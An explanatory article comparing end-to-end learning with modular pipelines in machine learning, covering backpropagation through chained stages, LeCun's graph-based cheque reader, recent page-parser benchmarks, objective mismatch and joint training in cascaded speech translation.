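# End-to-end learning versus modular pipelines in machine learning

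## What separates an end-to-end system from a pipeline

End-to-end learning and modular pipelines are two ways to build a computer system that turns a raw input, such as a photograph or a recording, into a useful output, such as a number or a sentence. A modular pipeline is a chain of stages, each with a named job. Engineers build and tune each stage separately, and each passes a defined output to the next. In end-to-end learning, they train the whole system at once on examples that pair raw inputs with the desired final outputs. The choice arises in document reading, speech recognition, translation, driving and language models, and engineers have argued over it since the 1990s.

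Reading the amount on a bank cheque is a small enough task to illustrate both kinds of system. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the usual pipeline for documents. A field locator finds the region of interest, which on a cheque is the box with the amount. A segmenter cuts that region into images of candidate characters, and a recogniser classifies and scores each one. A postprocessor, generally based on a stochastic grammar (rules that attach probabilities to strings), then selects the best string that the grammar allows, for example by replacing a letter O in the middle of an amount with a zero. The form in which one stage passes its output to the next is called an interface. Here the interfaces are a cropped picture, a set of smaller pictures and a set of scored characters. Engineers typically train the recogniser on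 single characters that have already been cut out and labelled. After assembling the pipeline, they adjust some of its parameters by hand to improve overall performance, a step that LeCun and colleagues thought tedious and "almost certainly suboptimal".

An end-to-end cheque reader is trained on cheque images labelled only with the amount. Nobody marks where the amount appears or where one digit ends and the next begins. The system predicts an amount, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts every part of the system to reduce it. Office work often produces such labels as a by-product. When people transcribe receipts or cheques, they fill in a database row but don't annotate individual words. *End-to-End Information Extraction without Token-Level Supervision* (2017) estimates that adding word-by-word annotation roughly doubles the work on each item.

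### How the final error reaches the first stage

A trainable system contains parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct one, usually averaged over many training examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its slope, often millions of times. Backpropagation efficiently computes all the slopes by working from the output back towards the input.

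Two stages are enough to see it work. Write the system as y = g(f(x)), where the first stage f computes an intermediate value h from the input x, and the second stage g computes the output y from h. Let each stage have one parameter and do nothing but multiply: h = a·x and y = b·h. Suppose x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, so that h = 6 and y = 3, while the correct output is 5. With the squared error as the loss L, the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope for the first stage's parameter as a product of three local slopes:

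$$\frac{dL}{da} = \frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{da} = (-4)\cdot(0.5)\cdot(2) = -4$$

The slope for b is simpler to calculate. It is −4 times h, or −24. Both slopes are negative, so both parameters should rise. Increasing each by one hundredth of the size of its slope brings a to 3.04 and b to 0.74. The output becomes about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25.

The middle factor, dy/dh, translated the error in the output into an error in h, so f could be corrected without anyone supplying a correct value for h. A pipeline does not use this factor. If an annotator had labelled the correct value of h as 6, f would have no error by its own measure, and engineers would leave it alone and make the whole correction in g.

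The same method works for a longer chain. At each module, from last to first, one multiplication gives the slopes for the module's own parameters and another gives the slope for its input, which is the previous module's output. LeCun and colleagues stated that, for this to work, each module must be continuous and, almost everywhere, differentiable (roughly, changing smoothly) with respect to both its parameters and its inputs. The modules need not be neural networks. But if *f* outputs a hard choice, such as "this character is a 7", a slight change in *a* usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the slope is zero and the final error cannot be used to correct *f*. In *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, Sperber and Paulik (2020) give this as the reason that passing a written transcript from a speech recogniser to a translator blocks ordinary backpropagation.

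### Three properties under one name

The cheque reader trained on amounts differs from the pipeline in more than one respect, and people use "end-to-end" for each of them. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, complained that the term "lacks distinction in many ways" and listed eight readings of it in their field alone: one joint model, one search that draws on all knowledge sources before deciding, joint training on one objective, one kind of training data, training from scratch, no secondary sources such as pronunciation dictionaries, no vocabulary built outside the model, and no knowledge of the task in the design of the network. Several of these concern speech only. Across fields, most of the confusion comes from running together three properties:

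- a single network in place of several parts;
- a single training objective, the final one, in place of an objective for each part;
- final labels only, with no labels for intermediate results.

A system can have all three and still depend on a separate earlier stage. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a single network trained at Google to read house numbers from photographs, a job that earlier systems had divided into localisation, segmentation and recognition. Training maximised the probability of the correct whole number. Google's internal dataset held tens of millions of transcribed numbers, with no boxes marking where the digits were. But a separate automated method first estimated the centre of each house number and cropped the picture around it. The network's input was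 therefore the output of another stage, and where the system's "ends" lie depends partly on which stage one counts as the first.

Systems that have one property and lack another are more instructive. *Attend, Copy, Parse* (Palm, Laws and Winther, 2018) describes an invoice reader built from parts with distinct jobs: one attends to a place on the page, one copies the text found there, and one rewrites it in a standard format, so that "23rd July 2018" becomes "2018-07-23". The parts were trained together on more than 1.1 million invoices, using the value of each field as the label. As the paper points out, such labels give the total but not its location on the page, which word-level labels would provide. The system therefore has several parts but a single objective (apart from a term that keeps the attention from collapsing early in training), and its labels are for the final output only. It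 is perhaps the nearest real counterpart to the imagined cheque reader, although it also depends on an earlier stage, since its input includes words already extracted by a text-recognition engine.

Layer-wise pretraining, an early deep learning technique, produces a single network without using labels for the intermediate outputs, but it trains each layer on a separate objective. Researchers trained the first layer by itself, for instance to reconstruct its input from a compressed form, then trained the next layer on the first one's output, and so on. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, calls this the exact opposite of end-to-end learning, so the absence of intermediate labels is not enough to make a system end-to-end.

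Speech translation offers two more examples of systems that mix the two approaches. A "direct" model turns speech into text in another language without producing a transcript, so it looks fully end-to-end in use. But recordings paired with translations are scarce, and Sperber and Paulik found that most of the recent work used transcripts during training, for example through an auxiliary model that shares parameters with the main one and is discarded afterwards. Conversely, Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, kept the recogniser and translator of a two-stage system but optimised all their parameters jointly. Sperber and Paulik classify systems separately by how they compute an answer and by what supervision they receive, and they see many intermediate points between end-to-end systems and pipelines.

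Learning theorists sometimes use "end-to-end" to describe only the labels used in training. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies models that reach an answer through a sequence of steps, and defines an end-to-end learner as one that receives only the final state of that sequence for each example. The model still computes step by step, but it gets no feedback on the intermediate steps.

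Because "end-to-end" has so many senses, two people can disagree about it without disagreeing on any fact. Kapse (2026), in the single-author preprint *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, argues, roughly, that engineers cannot see inside an end-to-end driving system, which he defines as one learned module that replaces all the others. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a field that has moved towards more inspectable planning, and their definition deliberately admits systems with structured internal representations, so long as training serves the final driving plan. Their examples include UniAD, which has parts for detecting objects, mapping the road and predicting motion. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) files UniAD under "modular end-to-end", and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*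 (2026) presents the end-to-end paradigm as interconnected modules with backpropagation running across them. UniAD would not count as end-to-end on Kapse's definition, so his complaint about single networks and Guan and colleagues' optimism about structured ones could both be correct.

Glasmachers defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based training applied to the system as a whole. This definition fits most of these uses and does not specify how many parts the system has. Its core requirement is that all parts are trained jointly, from raw input to final output, on the final objective. A strict form also rules out labels for anything in between.

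Glasmachers points out that when engineers train a system end to end, the roles of its modules are only suggestions, because nothing in the procedure forces a module to do the job it was designed for. In the two-stage example above, any a and b whose product is 2.5 give the correct output of 5, so h may end up as 5 or 500 with no effect on the loss. If the designer meant h to be a distance in metres, joint training on the final answer gives no reason to expect that it still is one. The labels on a diagram of a jointly trained system therefore may not describe what its modules do.

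### The three positions and where they part

Most contributions to the dispute come down on one of three sides.

The end-to-end view is that every part of a system should be trained on the final result, because hand-designed interfaces between stages discard information and separate objectives pull the stages away from the real goal. With enough data, the argument goes, a system trained as a whole will learn better intermediate steps than its designers could have specified. Not needing intermediate labels is a large part of the appeal.

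If people can understand the output of every stage in a pipeline, engineers can test each stage alone, trace failures to it, and replace it while the rest keeps running. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that dividing a system into meaningful components can also reduce the amount of training data needed, in some cases exponentially.

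A system can keep named parts, and labels for what passes between them, while the gradient of the final objective trains all the parts together. Guan and colleagues argue that the distinction that matters in driving is whether the intermediate representations serve safe and feasible planning, not merely whether they exist.

These positions part on four questions, and the properties separated above do not bear on them equally.

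Whether joint training reduces errors in the final output can depend on what counts as a fair comparison. When both are trained on the same recordings paired with translations, a direct speech translator avoids several weaknesses of the two-stage system. But the two-stage system can also learn from large collections of transcribed speech and of translated text, which a purely direct model cannot use. Sperber and Paulik judged in 2020 that end-to-end models had had mixed success against two-stage systems.

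*Data needed.* The data a system needs depends more on its labels than on its architecture. Palm and colleagues note that final values are plentiful but hard to learn from, while word-level labels are scarce but easier to learn from. End-to-end training therefore needs fewer labels per example, but training on intermediate labels needs fewer examples. The choice of labels can also affect how much computation learning takes. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* cites a result that, for some simple step-by-step models, learning from final answers alone is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even where learning each next step is efficient.

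People can read the internal steps of a pipeline because somebody designed the interface between them to be readable. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021), a primer on dialogue systems, notes that some end-to-end models mirror the modules of the older pipeline, though they do not have to. The mirrored modules may not keep their old meaning after joint training, as h in the small example shows, so this has to be measured in each system.

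End-to-end systems and pipelines differ in how their safety can be shown. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) credits modular systems with predictable behaviour within their established capabilities, thanks to clearly defined intermediate outputs and deterministic rules. Advocates of pipelines want to use these properties to argue for safety one part at a time. But stages that pass their own tests can still fail in combination, so the complete system needs testing either way. The dispute is over how much those tests can establish about rare situations if the system has no intermediate outputs with a fixed meaning to check.

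## Document reading, from bank cheques to page parsers

Banks spent a great deal of time and money entering cheque amounts by hand in the 1990s, so even an imperfect reading machine could pay for itself. The banks' threshold was for it to read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and send the rest to human operators. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio, 1997) described a commercial reader that kept the stages of a pipeline but trained them together on the error in the final amount. LeCun and colleagues, who published the full account a year later, said it was one of the first systems to meet the threshold on a realistic mix of business and personal cheques.

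### Five stages that pass graphs

Each stage of an ordinary pipeline passes on one answer, whereas each stage of the researchers' design, the graph transformer network, passes on a graph of many scored answers. The graph consists of points joined by arrows, called arcs. Each arc carries an image or a label, along with a penalty, a number that is low when the image or label looks right. A path from the start of the graph to its end is one complete reading, and its penalty is the sum of its arcs' penalties.

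The cheque reader built its graphs in five steps:

1. The field locator picks out rectangular zones that may contain the amount. Business cheques have no standard layout, and a date or cheque number can look like an amount, so it keeps several candidates. Each zone gets a penalty based on features such as its position and size.
2. The segmenter cuts each zone into pieces of ink, making more cuts than it needs. Its graph contains the possible ways of grouping neighbouring pieces into characters.
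3. The recogniser, a neural network called LeNet-5, scores each candidate against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for badly formed ones. One arc in the old graph becomes 96 in the new one.
4. The grammar stage compares this graph with another that contains every well-formed amount. It keeps only the paths that appear in both and adds their penalties.
5. The last stage finds the path with the lowest total penalty, using an efficient search method called the Viterbi algorithm, and reads off the amount.

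Suppose someone writes a 4 as two strokes that do not quite touch. A segmenter that had to choose a single segmentation might cut between them, and the recogniser would then receive a stray mark and a 1. The mistake would pass to later stages, which could not recover the 4. This is called error propagation. In the graph, the joined and the separated strokes are both still available when the recogniser and the grammar add their evidence, so a low penalty for the 4 can outweigh a doubtful cut. But if the locator never proposes the right zone, or the segmenter never makes the right cut, no path gives the correct amount.

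### The training loss

The only label for each cheque is the correct amount. Several paths may spell it, because different ways of cutting up the ink can lead to the same digits. LeCun and colleagues therefore combined the penalties of a whole set of paths S into one number, the forward penalty, where p_i is the penalty of path i:

$$F(S) = -\log \sum_{i \in S} e^{-p_i}$$

The forward penalty is never higher than the lowest penalty in the set, and it falls as more good paths join. The loss is the forward penalty of the correct paths minus that of all paths:

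$$L = F(\text{correct}) - F(\text{all}) = -\log \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} e^{-p_i}}{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{-p_i}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the system assigns to the correct amount, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

In an example graph with three paths, the correct path has a penalty of 1.0 and the two wrong ones have penalties of 1.5 and 3.0. The exponentials of the negated penalties are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.641, gives probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The forward penalty is 1.0 for the correct path and about 0.445 for all three paths together, so the loss, which is the difference, is about 0.555. If the path with penalty 1.5 also spelled the correct amount, through a different segmentation, the loss would be about 0.08.

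The slope of the loss is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 for the correct path's penalty, and −0.35 and −0.08 for the other two. Gradient descent lowers the correct path's penalty and raises the other two, the close rival's more. The slope for a single arc is the sum of the slopes of the paths that use it. If only the correct path and its close rival share their first digit, that digit's arc has a slope of 0.43 − 0.35 = 0.08, and an arc common to all three paths has a slope of zero. Training therefore concentrates on the parts of the image where the readings differ.

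Backpropagation carries the gradients from the arcs into the recogniser and any other trainable function that produced a penalty. The labels on the arcs are discrete, but the gradient depends only on the penalties, which change smoothly.

A simpler loss would just lower the penalty of the correct path. LeCun and colleagues warned that a network could minimise this loss by giving every path a low penalty regardless of the image, a failure they called collapse. Subtracting the forward penalty of all paths removes the incentive, since lowering every path's penalty by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. After training, the same formula, with the system's own answer in place of the correct one, estimates how likely that answer is to be right, so the bank can send low-confidence cheques to a person.

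### How much joint training helped

The 1998 paper's most direct test of joint training used a different product, a recogniser for words written with a pen on a computer screen. The researchers first trained its network on about 100,000 single characters. They then trained the whole system on 3,500 lower-case words, with the loss described above, and tested it on 881 words from other writers. Joint training reduced word errors from 4.6% to 3.2% when a dictionary of 25,461 words restricted the answers, and from 22.5% to 17% without a dictionary.

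With the dictionary, the gain from joint training is about a dozen words out of 881. Some of that improvement may come from extra data, because the jointly trained version was also trained on 3,500 whole words that the earlier version had not used. An earlier change to the hand-designed preprocessing helped slightly more. Adjusting the size and slant of whole words instead of single characters cut word errors from 7.3% to 4.6%.

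They also tried a version without a segmenter, which sweeps the recogniser across the whole word, and a later stage resolves the overlapping results. Without a dictionary, joint training cut this version's word errors from 38% to 26%, the largest gain in the paper, but the version with a segmenter was still better, at 17%. One likely reason is that the recorded pen movement makes good cuts easy to find.

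The evidence for joint training on cheques is weaker than the headline result suggests. The engineers set the initial parameters of the field locator and segmenter by hand. They trained the recogniser separately, first on 500,000 character images and then on characters cut from real cheques. They then trained only a small subset of the parameters jointly. In practice, they could propagate gradients back only as far as the segmenter, although in principle gradients could flow through the entire system.

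The finished system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, made errors on 1% and rejected 17%. On the same cheques, its predecessor read 68% correctly, made errors on 1% and rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a framework that made it easy to test and adjust heuristics. They called the importance of joint training "only minor" in this task because it involved so few parameters. The cheque result is therefore better evidence for passing graphs between stages than for training the stages together. The product was a success. Bottou and colleagues reported that it processed millions of cheques a month, while the 1998 paper gives both millions a month and millions a day.

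### Page parsers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the task had grown from reading the amount on a cheque to reading a whole page. A page parser converts an image of a page into text, tables and formulas in reading order, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for structure. Most recent parsers use a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and generates text piece by piece. The main design choice is whether one model reads the page in a single pass or an earlier stage finds the layout first.

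*MDPBench* (2026), a benchmark of documents in many languages, sorts page parsers into families. Traditional pipelines chain separate models for layout, text, formulas, tables and reading order. Their quality varied widely. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) lists average error rates from 0.20 to 0.75 (0 is perfect) for three of them on the first version of OmniDocBench, the benchmark that most developers now use. Single-pass parsers such as olmOCR, from the Allen Institute for AI, start from a general vision-language model and train it further on document pages. Two-stage parsers such as MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL find the regions of the page and then read each one. They choose the region boxes before reading the contents, whereas the cheque reader used graphs to postpone this kind of decision.

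*dots.ocr* (2025) argued for a single model because jointly optimising detection, recognition and page structure reduces error propagation. For a while, though, systems with separate stages scored higher. The current OmniDocBench, version 1.6, has 1,651 pages, and its overall score averages the accuracy of text, formulas and tables on a scale of 100. On this version, dots.ocr scores 90.77 and the original olmOCR 85.74, compared with 93.04 for MinerU2.5.

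According to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), two-stage systems held the top three places until OvisOCR2, a single-pass model from Alibaba, passed them in July 2026 with 96.58. Its lead was short. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.83 for its own two-stage system and 96.87 for another called TeleOCR. In October Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, reported 96.74 for Alibaba's next single-pass model. They also compiled scores on PureDocBench, which includes degraded and rephotographed pages, and on MDPBench:

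| System | Design | OmniDocBench v1.6 | PureDocBench | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | two-stage | 95.22 | 63.34 | 67.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | two-stage | 95.75 | 70.07 | 71.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | two-stage | 96.34 | 65.44 | 78.9 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | two-stage | 96.83 | 74.60 | 73.0 |
| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | single pass | 94.74 | 67.58 | 76.8 |
| OvisOCR2 | single pass | 96.58 | 75.10 | 69.0 |
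| OvisOCR3 | single pass | 96.74 | 82.31 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | general model | 93.70 | 80.56 | 86.4 |

The differences at the top of OmniDocBench are too small to show which design is better. *WeVisDoc* (2026) cites an audit that confirmed 2,580 annotation errors among 21,353 scored blocks in the previous version, about 12%. The current version may have fewer errors, but a gap of a tenth of a point would mean little even at a much lower error rate. The pages are also easy. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes those in the previous version as relatively clean and digitally native. On photographs of pages from the same collection, GLM-OCR scores 85.08, about ten points below its result in the table. *P2TPO* (2026) points out that such photographed sets reuse OmniDocBench pages, so they test robustness but don't independently confirm the results.

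Scores differ much more between systems on PureDocBench and MDPBench, but the differences don't match the split between the two designs. OvisOCR2 and Xiaomi-OCR-0 have different designs and score half a point apart on PureDocBench. OvisOCR3 has the same size and single-pass design as OvisOCR2, yet it scores 7 points higher there and almost 20 points higher on MDPBench. Those gains must come from something other than the number of stages, most likely the training. Rankings also change with the kind of document. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that GLM-OCR came first in its OmniDocBench comparison but scored only 29.6 on ParseBench, a set of business documents. Most of these numbers come from developers comparing their own systems with competitors'.

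The single-pass models also relied on modular methods during training. OvisOCR2's developers needed Markdown labels for a large number of real pages, so they ran the pages through two-stage parsers, either PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 or MinerU2.5-Pro. They converted the outputs to a common format, filtered them, and dropped any batch in which spot checks found frequent errors. They also added synthetic pages, generating both the image and an exact label from the same HTML source. OvisOCR2 therefore learned partly from the output of the pipelines it overtook. For OvisOCR3, Xia and colleagues trained five larger specialist models, each for a different group of tasks, and then trained a single small network to imitate all five.

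OvisOCR2's training also included a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a larger model generated several versions of a page and was trained to favour those with higher rewards. The reward averaged accuracy on text, formulas and tables, using the same three measures as the OmniDocBench score, so the larger model was trained directly on the final objective. The smaller released model then learned from the larger one. Some of its lead may come from the close match between the reward and the test.

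### Cost and typical errors

*Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports that useful content covers less than half of a page on average, so a two-stage system that finds the layout first can skip the rest. OvisOCR2's developers argue that two-stage systems are harder to run than end-to-end ones because they usually need two models with different workloads.

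Prices for commercial systems do not follow this division neatly. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 configurations on 4,317 pages. LlamaParse's most expensive setting came first with 90.1 points out of 100, at 2.8 cents a page. Claude Opus 5.5, a general model reading the page directly, scored 85.7 at 6.5 cents, and LlamaParse's cheapest setting scored 84.6 at 0.4 cents. The best open-weight model scored 77.1. Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 did better on plain text (92.7 to 90.3) but much worse on charts (74.1 to 92.6). The ranking needs independent confirmation, because all of the paper's authors work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, and they chose the scoring rules.

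Two-stage parsers tend to go wrong at the boundary between the stages. If the layout stage misses the edge of a table or crops a formula badly, the recogniser cannot fully correct the error. On a set of difficult tables assembled by OvisOCR2's developers, four two-stage parsers left out 13% to 17% of the tables entirely, against 8% for OvisOCR2. However, some apparent boundary errors come from the benchmark. *TeleOCR* (2026) attributes most of its own system's formula errors to a mismatch between how the first stage divides the page and how the OmniDocBench annotators divided it.

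On long pages, single-pass parsers may omit passages, repeat them or stop too early. They can also invent text, and so can a two-stage parser if a vision-language model reads its regions. The cheque reader could mistake one character for another, but every path through its segmentation graph accounted for each piece of ink exactly once, a constraint that models generating text token by token don't have.

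Doulcet and colleagues show how easily a benchmark can miss this. On one page, a version of Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a table of percentages that was not in the document. An older metric gave this output 98.6 points, the same score as LlamaParse's output, which had no invented table. The new metric, which caps the score when it detects a serious error, gave Mistral's output 58.7 and LlamaParse's 100.

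Wrong digits are even easier to miss. On a page of 2,000 characters, misreading 1,250 as 1,350 lowers a character-accuracy score by only 0.05 points out of 100, though the error could matter more to the reader than the rest of the page. The text part of OvisOCR2's reward was a score of this kind, so a single wrong digit in a long passage barely affected the reward during reinforcement learning.

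## The case for joint training: lost information and mismatched objectives

Advocates of joint training make four complaints about pipelines. They say that stages pass on hard decisions and discard the evidence behind them, that errors multiply along the chain, and that engineers train later stages on cleaner input, such as neatly separated characters, than those stages receive in use. The fourth complaint is that each stage has its own measure of success, which can be a poor guide to what the user needs. For example, a page parser's reward may barely change when it misreads a digit, even though the reader needs the correct digit.

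The multiplication of errors is the easiest of these to quantify. If each of three stages is right 95% of the time, the chain is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of the time. This assumes that the stages fail independently and that any failure ruins the result, but neither is necessarily true. A noisy recording can make all three stages fail, and if they always failed on the same inputs, the chain would still be right 95% of the time. A later stage can also correct an earlier mistake, as the cheque grammar does when it turns a letter O into a zero.

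### Deciding too early

Suppose that a speech recogniser gives transcript A of a recording a probability of 0.6 and transcript B a probability of 0.4. The translator then assigns probabilities to two possible translations, y₁ and y₂, and to everything else:

| | y₁ | y₂ | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the transcript is A (0.6) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| If the transcript is B (0.4) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

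An ordinary pipeline passes on A alone, so the translator outputs y₁, which has only a 0.30 chance of being right. Summing over both transcripts gives y₂, with a chance of 0.54. Each stage picked the likeliest option it had. The loss came from the interface, which carried one transcript and no record of the doubt about it. The general rule for an input x, possible transcripts s and an output y is:

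$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\,P(s \mid x)$$

Sperber and Paulik describe the ordinary pipeline as an approximation that keeps only one term of this sum, which is intractable to compute in full. The formula is itself an approximation, because the translator's probability depends on the transcript and not on the sound. Even a sum over every transcript would lose the speaker's intonation. In English, intonation can show whether "this is my niece, Lucy" introduces Lucy or addresses her, and whether "cheese or jam" gives two examples or the only two choices. The two readings of each phrase have different Japanese translations.

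The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to turn this complaint into a proof. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function t, such as a recogniser that turns a recording X into a transcript t(X),

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

So a translator that receives only the transcript cannot recover what the transcript left out. But the theorem doesn't show that the missing information mattered. For example, a cheque reader that discards the colour of the ink normally loses nothing about the amount. The theorem also doesn't favour end-to-end networks, since each layer is a function of the layer before it and can lose information but not add any. Joint training lets the final error influence which information the system discards.

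The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does, though a reader with limited computing power can learn almost nothing from it. The paper defines usable information by how well a given family of models can predict the answer, so a processing step such as decryption can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two ideas by explaining that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. A transcript may therefore contain less information than the recording and still be a better starting point for a small translation model with little training data.

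### Better predictions, worse decisions

Objective mismatch occurs when a stage improves by its own measure but the whole system does not. Suppose a route planner uses predicted travel times to choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes, and road B, which takes 12. One model predicts 11.5 minutes for A and 11 for B. Its squared errors add up to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, and the planner picks B, the slower road. Another model predicts 5 and 8. Its squared errors add up to 25 + 16 = 41, yet the planner picks A. An engineer who tunes the prediction stage on squared error would keep the first model, even though it sends drivers down the slower road.

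Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed scoring the predictor by how much the chosen route's true cost exceeds the best route's. On this measure, the first model loses 2 minutes and the second loses nothing. The score changes only when the chosen route changes, and then it jumps, so they trained on a smoother substitute. In their shortest-path simulations, the benefit generally grew as the model's assumptions moved further from the process that generated the costs. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates why with a straight line, which cannot fit curved data everywhere. Least squares spreads the error over all the data, whereas training on the decision can put it where one road is so clearly better that the error doesn't change the choice.

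Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, found a similar mismatch in speech. Their system at Microsoft handled requests about air travel in two stages. A recogniser turned speech into words, and an understanding stage identified the task, such as showing flights, and filled in slots, such as the departure city. The researchers kept the understanding stage fixed and changed the recogniser's language model, the part that scores how likely a sequence of words is. The usual choice, a trigram model, predicts each word from the two before it. They trained one on 5,798 sentences. As the alternative they used the understanding model itself, which they had trained on about 1,700 sentences annotated with their meanings. The table gives error rates on 469 test sentences:

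| Recogniser | Language model | Word errors | Task errors | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | understanding model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on air-travel speech | trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on air-travel speech | understanding model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| None (correct transcript) | none | n/a | 2.3% | 5.1% |

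With the commercial recogniser, the alternative made almost 50% more word errors than the trigram model, yet the system understood more of the requests. In one case the alternative turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", which did no harm. The trigram model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the name of the airline.

With the better recogniser, however, the advantage on slots shrank to 0.2 points, too little to mean much on 469 sentences, although the advantage on tasks held up. Correct transcripts reduced slot errors much further than either language model did, so recognising words accurately still matters. Some of the gain may also have come from the alternative model's ready-made grammars for things like cities and dates, which the trigram model lacked, rather than from its training objective. Still, the underlying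 complaint has lasted. *Semantic Distance* (2021), from Meta, reports that word error rate is sometimes a poor indicator for understanding tasks because it counts wrong words without regard to meaning.

Model-based reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then uses the predictions to plan. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a simulated cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but accuracy across the whole range of possible situations had no clear relationship with reward.

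They then took one cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data rose slightly. A model can therefore predict accurately and still be bad for planning. But the researchers searched for this one deliberately, so the test is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such models. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) later concluded in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of the agent's actions.

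However, training on the final decision does not always give better results. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) studied problems such as deciding how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The separate method fits a model of demand with standard statistics and then calculates the best order. The integrated method chooses the model parameters that would have led to the cheapest orders on past data. The integrated method does better if no setting of the parameters matches the true pattern of demand. But if some setting does match it and data are plentiful, they proved that the separate method does better across the whole distribution of excess cost, not just on average.

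Liu explains that decisions filter out much of the information in the data. In the two-road example, predictions of 5 and 8 lead to the same choice as perfect predictions of 10 and 12, so a loss based on the choice is the same for both pairs, while squared error is higher for the first. Speech, images and traffic rarely match any model exactly, which favours the integrated method, but I expect its advantage to shrink as the separate stages get better.

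### What separate stages can fix by themselves

Engineers can remedy several of these losses while keeping the stages separate. The earlier stage can pass on several candidates, either as a list or as a graph like the cheque reader's. Engineers can also prepare the later stage for messy input by running the earlier stage over the training data and training the later one on the results. Sperber and Paulik describe a version that takes fewer resources, in which researchers insert artificial recognition errors into a translation model's training text.

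Tran, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?*, tested how much joint training adds once the separate stages are strong. They translated English TED talks into German with a recogniser followed by a translator. In one version of joint training, they maximised the probability of the correct translation summed over several transcripts, much like the weighted sum in the example above. In another, which Bahar and colleagues had designed, the recogniser passes on probabilities for each word instead of a definite choice. Tran and colleagues ran every system with and without further training of each stage, separately, on material from talks. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 100:

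| System | No further training on talks | Both stages trained further on talks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages, one transcript | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Separate stages, several transcripts | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Joint training, several transcripts | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Joint training, word probabilities | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Translator given the correct transcript | 32.5 | 33.7 |

Joint training initially raised scores by up to one point, but the gain disappeared once both separate stages had been trained further on talks. On a second test set, the two jointly trained systems still scored 0.3 points higher than the plain pipeline, but passing several transcripts between separate stages gave the same improvement. Bahar and colleagues had earlier reported gains of 0.6 and 1.8 points. Tran and colleagues attribute such gains to comparison with weaker pipelines, whose stages had not had this further training.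 Their evidence covers one language pair and one kind of speech.

They also translated each of the recogniser's top four transcripts and used the reference translation to pick the best result. This scored 34.2, slightly above the score with the correct transcript. They conclude that ranking transcripts better could greatly reduce error propagation. This probably overstates the benefit, because using the reference to pick the best of four translations would raise the score even if all four transcripts were equally good.

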